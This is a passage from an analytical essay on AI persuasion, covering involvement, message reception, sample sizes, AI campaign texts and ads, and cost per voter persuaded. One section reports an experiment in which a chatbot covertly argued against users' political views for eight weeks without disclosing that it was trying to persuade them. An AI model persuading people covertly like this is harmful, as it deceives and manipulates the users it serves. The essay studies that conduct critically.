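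This reply is convincing about the processes, but it is weak because it can explain nearly any effect of tailoring, just as the model can explain any effect of an AI label. To do more than supply terms for describing these effects, the reply has to imply something that could turn out to be false.

If inputs are all that matter, two similar people who receive the same words and think about them equally hard should change their minds by the same amount, even if an AI chose those words for only one of them. Researchers could test this by replaying conversations. One participant would talk to a chatbot that adapts to their replies. A second participant, with the same initial attitude and main concern, would also type replies, but the chatbot would send the messages written for the first.

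The first participant would probably be persuaded more, since replies written for someone else will sometimes miss the point. To test whether the model can account for this gap, the researchers would need to measure how much each person thought, and have a separate group with similar views rate how well each reply answered what the participant had just written. If the gap disappears among exchanges in which the replayed message fits equally well and both people think equally hard, the defender is right. If adaptation still persuades more, something about being answered, such as feeling listened to, has an effect that the arguments and amount of thought do not explain. The defender could call that feeling a cue, but would then have to predict that it matters most to people who think least.

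A simpler experiment would test the claim that matching can backfire. It would give people a matched or neutral static message with strong or weak arguments fixed beforehand, and use AI only to change the style. If matching added 1.5 points to the strong message and took 1.5 from the weak one, with the same standard deviation of 15 points, about 3,100 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point difference between those effects. Distracting half of a larger sample would show whether the harm to weak messages disappears when people can't think, as it should if matching works by increasing scrutiny. The model's explanation of the backfire effect would be in doubt if matching helped weak arguments as much as strong ones in people who were free to think and had shown no sign of bias.

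## Can a mass audience be treated as uniformly low in involvement?

Most people in a large audience have little stake in any one issue, but the people who do differ from issue to issue. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) takes up the political scientist Philip Converse's idea of issue publics, which are mostly separate groups of citizens with strong opinions about one narrow subject. A farmer may follow every change in water law and ignore pensions, while a retired teacher does the reverse.

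Suppose 1,000 people receive messages about 20 issues, and each person cares deeply about two. If the issues attract equal numbers, each has 100 involved people and 900 uninvolved ones. A survey would find low involvement in all 20 issues, even though everyone cares deeply about two of them. "The low-involvement public" can therefore only mean the audience for a particular message, and its members change with the subject.

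Involvement also changes with time. A tenant may scroll past an article on rent control in March, then read every line in June after the landlord raises the rent. Because involvement depends on the person, the issue and the moment, a campaign cannot compile a lasting list of uninvolved people.

### Interest, knowledge, need for cognition and distraction

The Elaboration Likelihood Model distinguishes factors that reduce people's motivation to think about a message from those that reduce their ability to do so. Researchers often treat the two as the same.

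| Reason for little scrutiny | What it limits | How long it lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low interest in the issue | Motivation | Until the issue becomes relevant | A tenant skims an article on mortgage relief |
| Low knowledge of the issue | Ability | Until the person learns more | A patient reads closely about drug patents but can't judge the claims |
| Low need for cognition | Motivation, on most issues | Often years | Someone dislikes long arguments of any kind |
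| Distraction | Ability | Minutes | A parent reads a post while cooking |

Telling a tenant that a relief scheme also covers renters would make them read about it more carefully. A similar appeal would not help a patient who is already trying to understand the message.

Kam (2005), in *Who Toes the Party Line?*, compared political awareness with need for cognition in experiments on 309 students at an American university. They read an article about a proposed ban on food irradiation, on which the parties had taken no clear stand. Every version gave the same arguments for and against the ban, but some named no party, some said that Democrats had proposed it, and some said that Republicans had. Students could follow their party or go by how much they trusted science, which Kam measured separately.

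Students who knew little about which offices political figures held tended to follow their party, and their trust in science made no clear difference. Among the most knowledgeable students, trust in science mattered a great deal and the party's position hardly mattered. Need for cognition did not divide the students in this way, and Kam concludes that this awareness, unlike need for cognition, predicts which route people take.

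Kam's conclusion about need for cognition is the weaker of the two. Kam measured it with only two questions and had about 250 students in the analysis. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of −0.57 to 1.10 for how much it changed reliance on the party. The estimate for awareness, −0.55, falls just inside that range, so the study does not rule out an equally large effect for need for cognition. Knowing who holds which office also reflects interest in politics, so the aware students may have looked past the party label because they were able to, or because they cared more.

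### Why the least attentive may change least

People can't respond to a message they never take in. John Zaller built this into the theory of opinion change in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, drawing on earlier work by Converse and the psychologist William McGuire. In its simplest form:

chance of change = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

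To receive a message, a person must both see and understand it. Fournier, Cutler and colleagues (2005) explain in *Who Responds to Election Campaigns?* that political attention makes people more likely to receive messages but less likely to accept those that conflict with their views, because attentive people come across more messages and know enough to recognise the conflict.

In the invented example below, an ordinary campaign reaches 10% of the least attentive people, 50% of the moderately attentive and 90% of the most attentive. A much louder campaign reaches 80%, 95% and 99%.

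| Group | Chance of accepting once received | Chance of change, ordinary campaign | Chance of change, loud campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least attentive | 60% | 6% | 48% |
| Moderately attentive | 40% | 20% | 38% |
| Most attentive | 10% | 9% | 10% |

In an ordinary campaign, moderately attentive people change their opinions most, because most of the least attentive miss the message and most of the highly attentive reject it. Inattentive people are the most likely to accept a message they receive, but they are the easiest to persuade overall only when the message is hard to miss.

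Experiments on AI persuasion mostly measure acceptance, because researchers show the message to every participant. With these invented numbers, the least attentive group would look the most persuadable by a wide margin in such an experiment, but an ordinary campaign would persuade fewer of them than of any other group.

The distinction may also help reconcile Kam's result with Zaller's data. Zaller reports that in 2008 the best-informed American voters held the most consistently partisan opinions across issues as different as Iraq, taxes and abortion, and suspects that many had simply adopted their side's positions. Kam found that the least aware students were the ones who followed their party. But the article Kam used stated the parties' positions, so everyone who read it received the cue, whereas in ordinary life people have to follow politics to learn them. Zaller accepts that well-informed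 voters may also have reached their positions by reasoning from their own values.

Tests of Zaller's theory in real campaigns have given mixed results. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, used interviews with 3,609 voters during the 1988 Canadian election, which centred on a free trade agreement with the United States. Reception rose with awareness, as the theory predicted. In the most aware third of voters, 65% knew where the parties stood on ties with the United States, compared with 30% in the least aware third. The theory also implied that, among people who had received the messages and were inclined against the agreement, the most aware would move further. Instead, their estimated probability of supporting it fell by 0.55 during the campaign, compared with 0.66 for the least aware.

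A defender of the theory could say that the free trade debate was so intense that awareness stopped mattering. Dobrzynska and Blais object that the theory defines a message's intensity and familiarity so loosely that it is easy to choose values that fit the result after seeing it. The Elaboration Likelihood Model has the same weakness when one cue can play several roles.

Fournier and colleagues surveyed 2,252 voters during Ontario's 2003 election and found that the campaign mostly influenced people who were well informed and also torn between the parties. Being informed therefore makes people resistant when most of what they know favours one side, but an attentive person with good reasons on both sides may be the easiest to persuade.

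### Which people did AI persuade most?

Hackenburg and colleagues provide the most detailed breakdown by type of person in their 2026 experiments. They divided participants by 14 characteristics into 49 subgroups. AI was significantly more persuasive than human persuaders in 45 of them, by 3.3 to 9.0 points.

Only two of the 14 characteristics reliably changed the size of that advantage after Hackenburg and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. AI's advantage was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. It was 8.7 points among people whose initial attitude was relatively unfavourable and 3.7 among those who were more favourable, perhaps partly because people who already agree have less room to increase their agreement.

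These figures measure AI's advantage over human persuaders, not how persuadable people are. Suppose AI moves people who know little by 13 points and humans move them by 6, while AI moves knowledgeable people by 15 points and humans move them by 9.6. AI's advantage would be 7.0 points in the first group and 5.4 in the second, as in the study, yet the knowledgeable people would be easier to persuade. The subgroup results therefore show that AI's lead over humans was widespread, but not that uninformed people changed their minds most.

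Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the kind of persuader. So AI's effect was not limited to people who were already sympathetic, though everyone in the study had volunteered for such conversations.

Two explanations fit AI's larger lead among people with little knowledge equally well. These people may treat a large number of claims as a cue, or more of the claims may have been new to them.

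*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) comes closer to measuring persuadability itself. It pooled three experiments and found that persuaders succeeded more often with people lower in need for cognition, by 3.9 percentage points for each standard deviation. Persuaders would therefore succeed about 8 percentage points more often with someone one standard deviation below the average than with someone one standard deviation above it. After correction for testing ten traits, the link with changes in participants' confidence was statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the link with persuaders' success just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.054).

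The researchers suggest that people who dislike effortful thinking were less willing to work through fluent replies packed with information. They also think that a willingness to think may protect people better than expertise. Both suggestions are plausible, but under the Elaboration Likelihood Model, people who enjoy thinking should resist mainly weak arguments. Because the analysis adjusted for whether the persuader was arguing for the truth, it doesn't show whether these people resisted falsehoods in particular or all persuasion.

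Other AI studies have found little variation of this kind. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), people moved towards the side that a language model favoured, and the size of this effect did not clearly depend on how widely they followed the news, how familiar they were with language models or how much they trusted them. The effect was therefore not confined to the least engaged. But the main sample had only 1,523 people, so the study could have missed moderate differences, and someone who follows many news sources may still have no interest in the issue. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no sign that people's self-reported knowledge changed the effect of a warning about political bias in AI, but this does not show whether knowledgeable people are harder to persuade without a warning.

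### Do different groups move together?

The political scientist Alexander Coppock has argued that people respond to persuasive information far more uniformly than most theories suggest. In a draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) accepts that information does not have exactly the same effect on everyone. He defends the weaker claim that it does not push some groups in the opposite direction from others, and adds that the differences between groups are usually too small to matter politically.

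In one of Coppock's examples, he and two colleagues asked people to read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. They tested it on about 1,000 online workers and on a separate sample of policy professionals, such as congressional staff and journalists. On a seven-point scale, Democrats and Republicans started more than a point apart among the online workers and about 2.5 points apart among the professionals. The article moved both parties in both samples by half a point to a full point.

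In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people and found small effects whoever the viewer was. Coppock (2022) concludes that persuasive messages rarely if ever backfire.

This undercuts the Elaboration Likelihood Model less than it might seem to, because Coppock's groups are mostly parties and demographic categories, each of which contains both careful and careless readers. Suppose a message moves careful readers by 8 points and careless ones by 2. If 45% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans read it carefully, the parties move by an average of 4.7 and 4.4 points, nearly in parallel, even though careful readers move four times as far as careless ones.

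Jamie Druckman makes a related objection in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a written discussion of the book. He points out that theories such as the Elaboration Likelihood Model predict that people differ in ability and motivation, and that Coppock did not explore those differences.

The flat tax experiment is harder to dismiss. Policy professionals presumably know and care more about tax than online workers, and Coppock says the article lacks strong evidence for its claims. The Elaboration Likelihood Model suggests that the article should persuade the professionals less, but the two groups' views moved by a similar amount. Nobody measured the strength of the arguments in the model's sense, and the online workers may have read carefully because they were paid. Even so, a large difference between engaged and unengaged readers should have been visible in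 this experiment.

Coppock's evidence also suggests that one of the model's predicted effects is less common in practice. Under the model, a weak message should persuade careful readers less, and in extreme cases it can push them the other way. If that happened often, groups with many careful readers should sometimes show it.

Persuasion may move different groups in parallel only when it relies on information. Baxter-King and colleagues (2025) tested several types of health message, including some about booster vaccinations. When factual information and official guidance worked, they moved Democrats and Republicans by similar amounts. Endorsements divided people by party, backfired overall or had no effect. If the effects of cues such as endorsements depend on the reader much more than the effects of facts do, AI messages full of facts would appear to affect everyone similarly, but the same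 system could divide an audience through its choice of endorsers.

Messages also differ in how well they work, in ways that are hard to predict. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 617 advertisements that American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. The average advertisement changed vote choice by 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points, depending on the election, and the true effects of individual advertisements typically differed from the average by about half of that average. Features that predicted success in 2018 often did not predict it in 2020. A change in the mix of audiences could explain this, but so could changes in the candidates, the news or the advertisements.

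### Why small differences need very large samples

A study large enough to show clearly that a message works may still be too small to show whom it works on. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). In an experiment with N people, half of whom receive a message, the standard error of the message's average effect is 2σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of their attitudes. If half the people are involved in the issue and half are not, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' effects is twice as large, at 4σ/√N.

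Gelman then supposes that this difference is half as large as the average effect. Its standard error is twice as large, so its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the average effect's. Because precision grows with the square root of the sample size, detecting the difference takes 4² = 16 times as many people as detecting the average effect.

With σ = 15 points and an average effect of 5 points, an 80% chance of detection requires:

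- For the average effect of 5 points: N = (2.8 × 2 × 15 / 5)² ≈ 282
- For a difference of 2.5 points between groups: N = (2.8 × 4 × 15 / 2.5)² ≈ 4,516

That calculation assumes two groups of equal size. On an issue that only 10% of people care about, the small group makes the comparison much less precise, and the second number rises to about 12,500.

A study of only 282 people has about a 10% chance of detecting the 2.5-point difference. Estimates from such studies that reach statistical significance will, on average, be more than three times the true difference. Many small studies can therefore fail to detect the difference while a few exaggerate it.

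Some interactions are easier to detect. If a message moved involved people by 10 points and uninvolved people by nothing, the difference between the groups would be twice the average effect, and 282 people would be enough to detect it. Studies with several thousand participants can rule out the very large differences that the early experiments on involvement suggested, provided that they measure involvement and vary the arguments, but few AI studies have done both.

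### What can't an average tell us?

Even a perfectly precise average shift does not show which route persuaded each person. An average of 5 points could mean that half the audience moved 8 points and the other half 2, or that a fifth moved 13 points and the rest 3. Everyone could also have moved 5 points, some because of the arguments and others because of a cue.

Breaking the average down by subgroup helps only if the subgroups correspond to different ways of thinking. Coppock makes this point about his own experiments: "I know whether, but I don't know how." Researchers can randomly assign a message, but each person then decides how much to think about it. People who think more may also be older, better informed or more sceptical, and any of these could explain why they respond differently.

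Averages can hide differences between participants, some of which are visible in conversation transcripts. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) report from their analysis of the conversations in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy study that some participants resisted because they thought the chatbot was gullible. One told it that it took "anything that is written out or told to you as the truth". Someone else could read the same chatbot reply as the verdict of an expert with access to all available knowledge. Wardle and colleagues argue that researchers should ask people how they think an AI works before the conversation starts. The answers would still not show which route to persuasion a person took, because a belief that chatbots repeat official sources uncritically can be a quick excuse to stop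 listening or a considered reason to discount the evidence.

Because involvement varies by issue, researchers could compare each person with themselves. They could ask people a week in advance how much each of several policy areas matters to them. They could then give each person strong or weak messages, chosen at random, about unfamiliar proposals in an area they care about and in one they don't. Need for cognition would be the same in both cases, so it could not explain why argument quality mattered more in one than in the other. Unfamiliar proposals would reduce differences in knowledge, although people probably know more about the areas they care about. Giving a random half of the participants a distracting task would show how much of the difference depends on having the chance to think. Large AI studies already recruit people for repeated sessions on different issues, so the main additions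 would be the weak messages, the distracting task and the advance survey.

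## What happens when AI messages reach people who did not choose to listen?

Almost everyone in the experiments on AI persuasion had agreed to give a message some attention, usually for money. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants a fee that did not depend on how long they talked, so the length of those conversations suggests that people who have already started talking to a chatbot will often continue without extra pay. It is less clear what happens when an AI message has to get the attention of people who are doing something else.

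### Eight weeks of covert arguments

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's existing view without revealing that it was trying to persuade. The second and third groups used an unmodified chatbot, and the third group then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their minds.

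Eight weeks of covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Kalla puts the effects on a binary question about the policy at 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The covert effect may well be zero. If the three groups were the same size and nobody dropped out, the 95% margin of error for a difference between two of them would be about 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier views might reduce it to 0.05. With either margin, the confidence interval would include zero and fall well short of 0.36.

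Kalla's abstract does not report how often the policy came up, how good the chatbot's arguments were, or how closely people read them. Each of these could explain the gap.

Few exposures is the simplest explanation. People use chatbots for recipes, spreadsheets and homework, and many of them could go eight weeks without mentioning an economic policy. The figure of 0.034 is an average for the whole group, including anyone who never met a single argument. If those people's attitudes didn't change, then:

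effect on people who met the arguments = 0.034 ÷ share of the group who met them

| Share of users who met the arguments | Implied effect on those users |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.68 SD |
| 10% | 0.34 SD |
| 25% | 0.14 SD |
| 50% | 0.07 SD |
| 100% | 0.03 SD |

If just over 9% of users encountered the arguments, the covert chatbot was as persuasive to those users as the open conversation, but if all users encountered them, it hardly persuaded anyone.

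The covert arguments were probably weaker too. A chatbot hiding its purpose has to answer the user's request, which leaves room for perhaps a sentence or two about the policy. When it persuades openly, it can argue for the policy in every reply. When AI competed against elite debaters in 2026, it made about 37 claims per conversation.

Low elaboration is a less satisfying explanation by itself. Someone who asks for help with a payslip may give little attention to a passing remark about the minimum wage, but the Elaboration Likelihood Model predicts that inattentive people still respond to cues, and a chatbot that has been useful for weeks should be a fairly good cue. These users also had no warning that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and in other experiments warnings made AI less persuasive. If they saw the arguments often and still did not change their minds, that would be hard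 to explain with the model. A defender of the model could say that cue-based attitudes fade quickly, so any effect the chatbot had in the second week was gone by the eighth.

The conversation logs could help separate these explanations. Kalla assigned the chatbots at random, so users who mentioned the policy to the covert chatbot can be fairly compared with those who mentioned it to the unmodified one, as long as the covert chatbot did not affect how often the policy came up. The comparison would be imprecise, though. If 10% of each group mentioned the policy, there would be about 105 people on each side, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.39 standard deviations. A better experiment would have the chatbot raise the policy itself, once for some users and twenty times for others, with strong or weak arguments.

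Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. This reasoning holds for chatbots that let the user choose the subject. It is less reassuring about how easily users can be persuaded, since the third group's views shifted a long way once such a conversation had begun.

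### Campaigns that text first

In the 2026 US midterm elections, some political campaigns used AI to start text-message conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that work from campaign-approved material, can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what voters care about. Some also try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, used such chatbots despite being "personally pretty against AI", because he wanted voters to feel listened to.

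Most people do not reply. In a Wisconsin court election, the group Defend Our Courts used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that over 10,000 responded. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a midterm campaign with a slightly higher reply rate. An AI-texting company gave NPR much higher figures (*Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, 2026).

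| Who reported the figure | Share who replied | Share of repliers who continued |
|---|---|---|
| Defend Our Courts, to Wisconsin Public Radio | about 0.9% | – |
| A midterm campaign, cited by Tadepalli | 1.7% | 10–20%, for an hour or more |
| An AI-texting company, to NPR | 5–10% | 10–20%, for ten or more texts |

Multiplying the two columns gives the share of people who had anything like a conversation. That share is 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters for the midterm campaign and 50 to 200 of every 10,000 people for the company. The company also reported 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, or about 1%. This fits its other figures if each text went to a different person and "conversation" means one of the longer exchanges. The company has a reason to choose flattering numbers because it sells the service.

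Even the longer exchanges may have involved little attention. Someone who answers a text at six and again at seven has been in contact with the chatbot for an hour but may have spent only two minutes on it. A reply can also be a request to stop. None of these figures measures whether anyone changed their mind. Measuring that would require comparing the recipients with similar voters who received no texts.

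Being contacted by an AI may itself put people off. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and UK to imagine hearing from a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they had named. The message came from a human campaigner in some versions and a chatbot in others. It reports penalties both for trying to persuade and for using AI. People may react more strongly to an imagined text than to a real one, which they can ignore.

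The low reply rates matter for applying the Elaboration Likelihood Model because people who answer a political text and keep going are probably more interested in politics than those who ignore it. A campaign may therefore text a million people, most of whom have little stake in the election, and end up talking with the few thousand who care. The uninvolved majority sees one short static message, perhaps only its first line.

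### Advertisements made with AI

Campaigns spent far more on AI advertisements, which don't require a reply. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) identified at least 164 political advertisements that campaigns had generated or enhanced with AI by early September. Spending on them had reached $137 million by mid-October, according to the project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the final total at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 election cycle. That would put the 2024 figure at no more than about $62,000.

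These sums are what campaigns paid to show the advertisements, so they say little about how much AI was in them. "Generated or enhanced" can cover a wholly synthetic video or an ordinary one with a single altered image. About 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups, according to Deck. (Tadepalli gives the same percentage for spending, which is a different quantity.)

Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, so most viewers would have had no label to react to. Campaigns may have omitted disclosures to avoid voters' distrust. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a study by the foundation of a political consultants' association, in which researchers added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos. Voters were significantly more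 distrustful of videos with a disclaimer. Distrust doesn't necessarily change votes, but consultants who expect it are unlikely to disclose AI use voluntarily. Even so, only 20% of Republican consultants and 11% of Democratic ones thought it ethical to make an entire advertisement with AI and not disclose it.

There is no particular reason to expect an AI-made advertisement to persuade its viewers more than any other. Hewitt and colleagues expect campaign advertisements to have much smaller effects in the field than in the experiments they analysed, which measured vote choice immediately after viewing.

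### Is AI persuasion missing from real life?

AI beats expert human persuaders in experiments, but Tadepalli finds no sign of this power in elections or on social media. Republicans bought most of the AI advertising in 2026 and lost badly. If the advertisements had produced a late swing, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli also cites a report from Poynter, a journalism institute, that campaigns themselves thought the advertisements were not very effective.

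The election result is weak evidence because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. If the advertisements added half a point to the Republican vote, a four-point polling error in the other direction would hide it, and pollsters can be wrong by that much just by misjudging who will vote. Parties that expect to lose may also spend more, which would make effective advertising look useless.

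Polls have a further problem as a test, because they already include any persuasion that took place before the pollster called. By the Wesleyan Media Project's running totals, campaigns had spent about 43% of the eventual $187 million by early September and 73% by mid-October. Only the effect of advertising after the final polls could appear as a polling error, and that was probably a small part of the whole. (Some of the later increase may be older advertisements that the researchers found late. In that case even more of the spending was early.)

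The text campaigns could not have had a detectable effect on the results either. If the Wisconsin chatbot had persuaded one in ten of the 10,000 people who responded, it would have gained 1,000 votes, equal to less than 0.1% of the people it texted. A poll could not detect a change that small.

The foreign influence operations in Tadepalli's evidence failed in a different way, before they could persuade anyone, because almost no one read their posts. OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT, from 2024, covered five, and none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads to real audiences. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The report would not include operations that avoided detection.

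This fits Tadepalli's explanation for the gap between experiments and real life. People in experiments volunteer their attention for long, dense conversations and trust the AI by default, while a canvasser first has to get people to listen. Kalla's experiment, which appeared nine days after Tadepalli's essay, supports this explanation better than the midterms do because it compares randomly assigned groups. The evidence so far makes large real-world effects look unlikely, but an effect of half a point, enough to decide a close race, could easily have gone unnoticed.

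### When people ask what to buy

Kalla's result may not carry over to commerce, where people often bring up the subject themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot which kettle to buy is certain to see a recommendation, but may not care much about the brand. Political messages rarely have an audience that is both certain to see them and uninvolved. Under the Elaboration Likelihood Model, the kettle shopper should respond to cues such as which kettle comes first or how many reviews it has, while a more involved shopper, such as someone choosing a hearing aid, should look harder at the reasons for the recommendation.

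A chatbot's influence on shoppers also depends on whose interests it serves. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) contrasts advice aligned with the buyer's interests with the job of a sales representative. It cites a randomised field test of a sales agent trained on commercial conversations. Such tests are the right way to study inattentive customers if they count everyone who saw the offer of a chat. If 2% of visitors open the chat and a quarter of them buy, the chatbot may look very persuasive, but those visitors might have bought anyway. It is more useful to compare sales among all the visitors who could have used the chatbot with sales among all those who could not.

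### Why reach varies more than persuasiveness

The number of people a message persuades depends on how many see it and how persuasive they find it. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that research has concentrated on persuasiveness, although exposure varies far more. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while a highly persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one. An average message that spreads widely will therefore usually have a larger total effect than a highly persuasive one that does not.

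The campaign advertisements that Hewitt and colleagues studied suggest how much a campaign could gain by choosing among many AI-written versions. In the 2020 races below the presidential level, the average effect was 1.2 points, and the true effects of different advertisements had a standard deviation of 0.5. If these effects follow a bell curve, AI writes many versions of similar quality, and the campaign can identify the best one without error, the best of 10 versions would have an expected effect of about 2.0 points. The best of 100 would have an expected effect of about 2.5 points, slightly more than double the average effect per viewer. The campaign could get nearly the same benefit by showing an average advertisement to twice as many people.

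Doubling an advertisement's effect is valuable to a campaign that has already paid for the airtime. In simulations by Hewitt and colleagues, the gains from testing advertisements were large enough to justify spending more than a tenth of the media budget on tests. They add that testing benefits wealthy campaigns most, because those campaigns can show the winning version to more people. AI that produces test versions cheaply could therefore increase wealthy campaigns' advantage.

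The argument about exposure works best for comparisons between similar messages, such as two posts or two videos. The difference in effect per person may be much larger between a post and a conversation. Reach and persuasiveness are also connected, since people may share a post because it convinced them. Platforms count a view when a video appears on the screen, whether or not anyone was looking at it.

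Making political messages easier to write does not increase the number of people who read them. If AI doubles the number of messages while people spend the same amount of time on politics, the average message gets half as much attention. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will continue to consume relatively little political news even when AI use is widespread, which would make it difficult to change public opinion durably at scale. This prediction could fail if people start routinely asking chatbots about politics.

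### What does it cost to persuade someone?

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, as Zaller's model does. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) reports Chen and colleagues' estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods, including the cost of reaching people.

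That is a saving of between a quarter and a half, which is modest for a technology that makes the words themselves almost free. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that being persuasive is the easy part and that getting hold of someone's attention is the difficulty. The arithmetic supports this. In its simplest form:

cost per supporter gained = cost of reaching one person ÷ (share who pay attention × effect on those who do)

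AI greatly reduces the cost of writing, but writing is only a small part of the cost of reaching someone. A sender still has to buy the airtime, the text messages or the place in a feed.

The effect on those who pay attention is also uncertain. In one of the framework's experiments, participants either talked to a chatbot running Claude 3.7 Sonnet or watched a 30- to 60-second campaign advertisement about one of three policies. The two were almost equally persuasive. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, by contrast, AI conversations moved people more than video advertisements typically do. If the first result is the better guide, a campaign gains little by getting people to talk to a chatbot instead of showing them a short video.

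### A chatbot few people answer and an advertisement many people see

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a campaign can either have a chatbot text a million people or show them a weak advertisement. Of those texted, 2% reply and 15% of the repliers have a real conversation, so 0.3% of the million pay attention. The conversation raises support among them by 10 percentage points. About 40% of people take in the advertisement, which raises their support by only 0.1 points. The chatbot therefore gains about 300 supporters, and the advertisement gains about 400.

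| | People reached | Share who pay attention | Effect on those people | Supporters gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 10 pp | 300 |
| Weak advertisement | 1,000,000 | 40% | 0.1 pp | 400 |

The advertisement gains more supporters, although the chatbot has a hundred times as much effect on each person who pays attention. They would gain the same number if 0.4% of people had a conversation with the chatbot. Real engagement rates can be lower or higher than that. The chatbot would gain 170 supporters at 0.17%, the lowest rate implied by Tadepalli's campaign, and 2,000 at 2%, the highest rate implied by the AI-texting company.

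Costs follow the same pattern. If each text costs 3 cents and each showing of the advertisement costs 2 cents, the chatbot costs $100 per supporter and the advertisement $50. Running the AI for 3,000 conversations at 5 cents each would add only $150 to a $30,000 bill. Making the AI free would therefore barely reduce the cost per supporter, while doubling the share of people who talk to it would halve that cost.

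So far the example leaves out any effect of the chatbot's opening text. Suppose 40% of the people who never have a conversation read that text, and it works on them as well as the weak advertisement did. This adds about 400 supporters, more than all the conversations combined. An experiment that recruited people to talk to the chatbot would not count these supporters.

Applying the 10-point effect to everyone would also be a mistake. The people who reply may already agree with the campaign, which leaves less room to persuade them, or they may be unusually curious and open to argument. If the campaign sent reminders or otherwise worked harder to get replies, it would bring in less interested people, and the average effect of a conversation would probably fall.

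### The step before elaboration

The Elaboration Likelihood Model describes what a person does with a message that is already in front of them. Zaller's model of opinion change also covers the earlier step, receiving the message. To combine the two, let r be the share of a population who receive a message and h the share of those people who think hard about it. Message C in the worked example of the model's predictions, which had strong arguments and plenty of cues, moved its readers by an average of 6 + 6h points. Across the whole population, its effect is:

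r × (6 + 6h)

Raising h from 10% to 50% increases the effect on each reader from 6.6 points to 9.0, or by 36%. Raising r from 1% to 2% doubles the total effect. A small increase in how many people receive a message can therefore add more to its total effect than a large change in how they think about it.

The two shares also affect each other. A campaign that widens its reach by showing its message to people watching football increases r and probably lowers h. A campaign that relies on people replying to texts has a tiny r but a fairly high h among those who reply.

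Some features of a message affect both whether people stop to look at it and whether they agree with it. A famous face, for example, can make someone stop scrolling and then give them a reason to agree. Experiments that show a post to every participant do not measure the first effect, which may matter more for a person who would otherwise have scrolled past.
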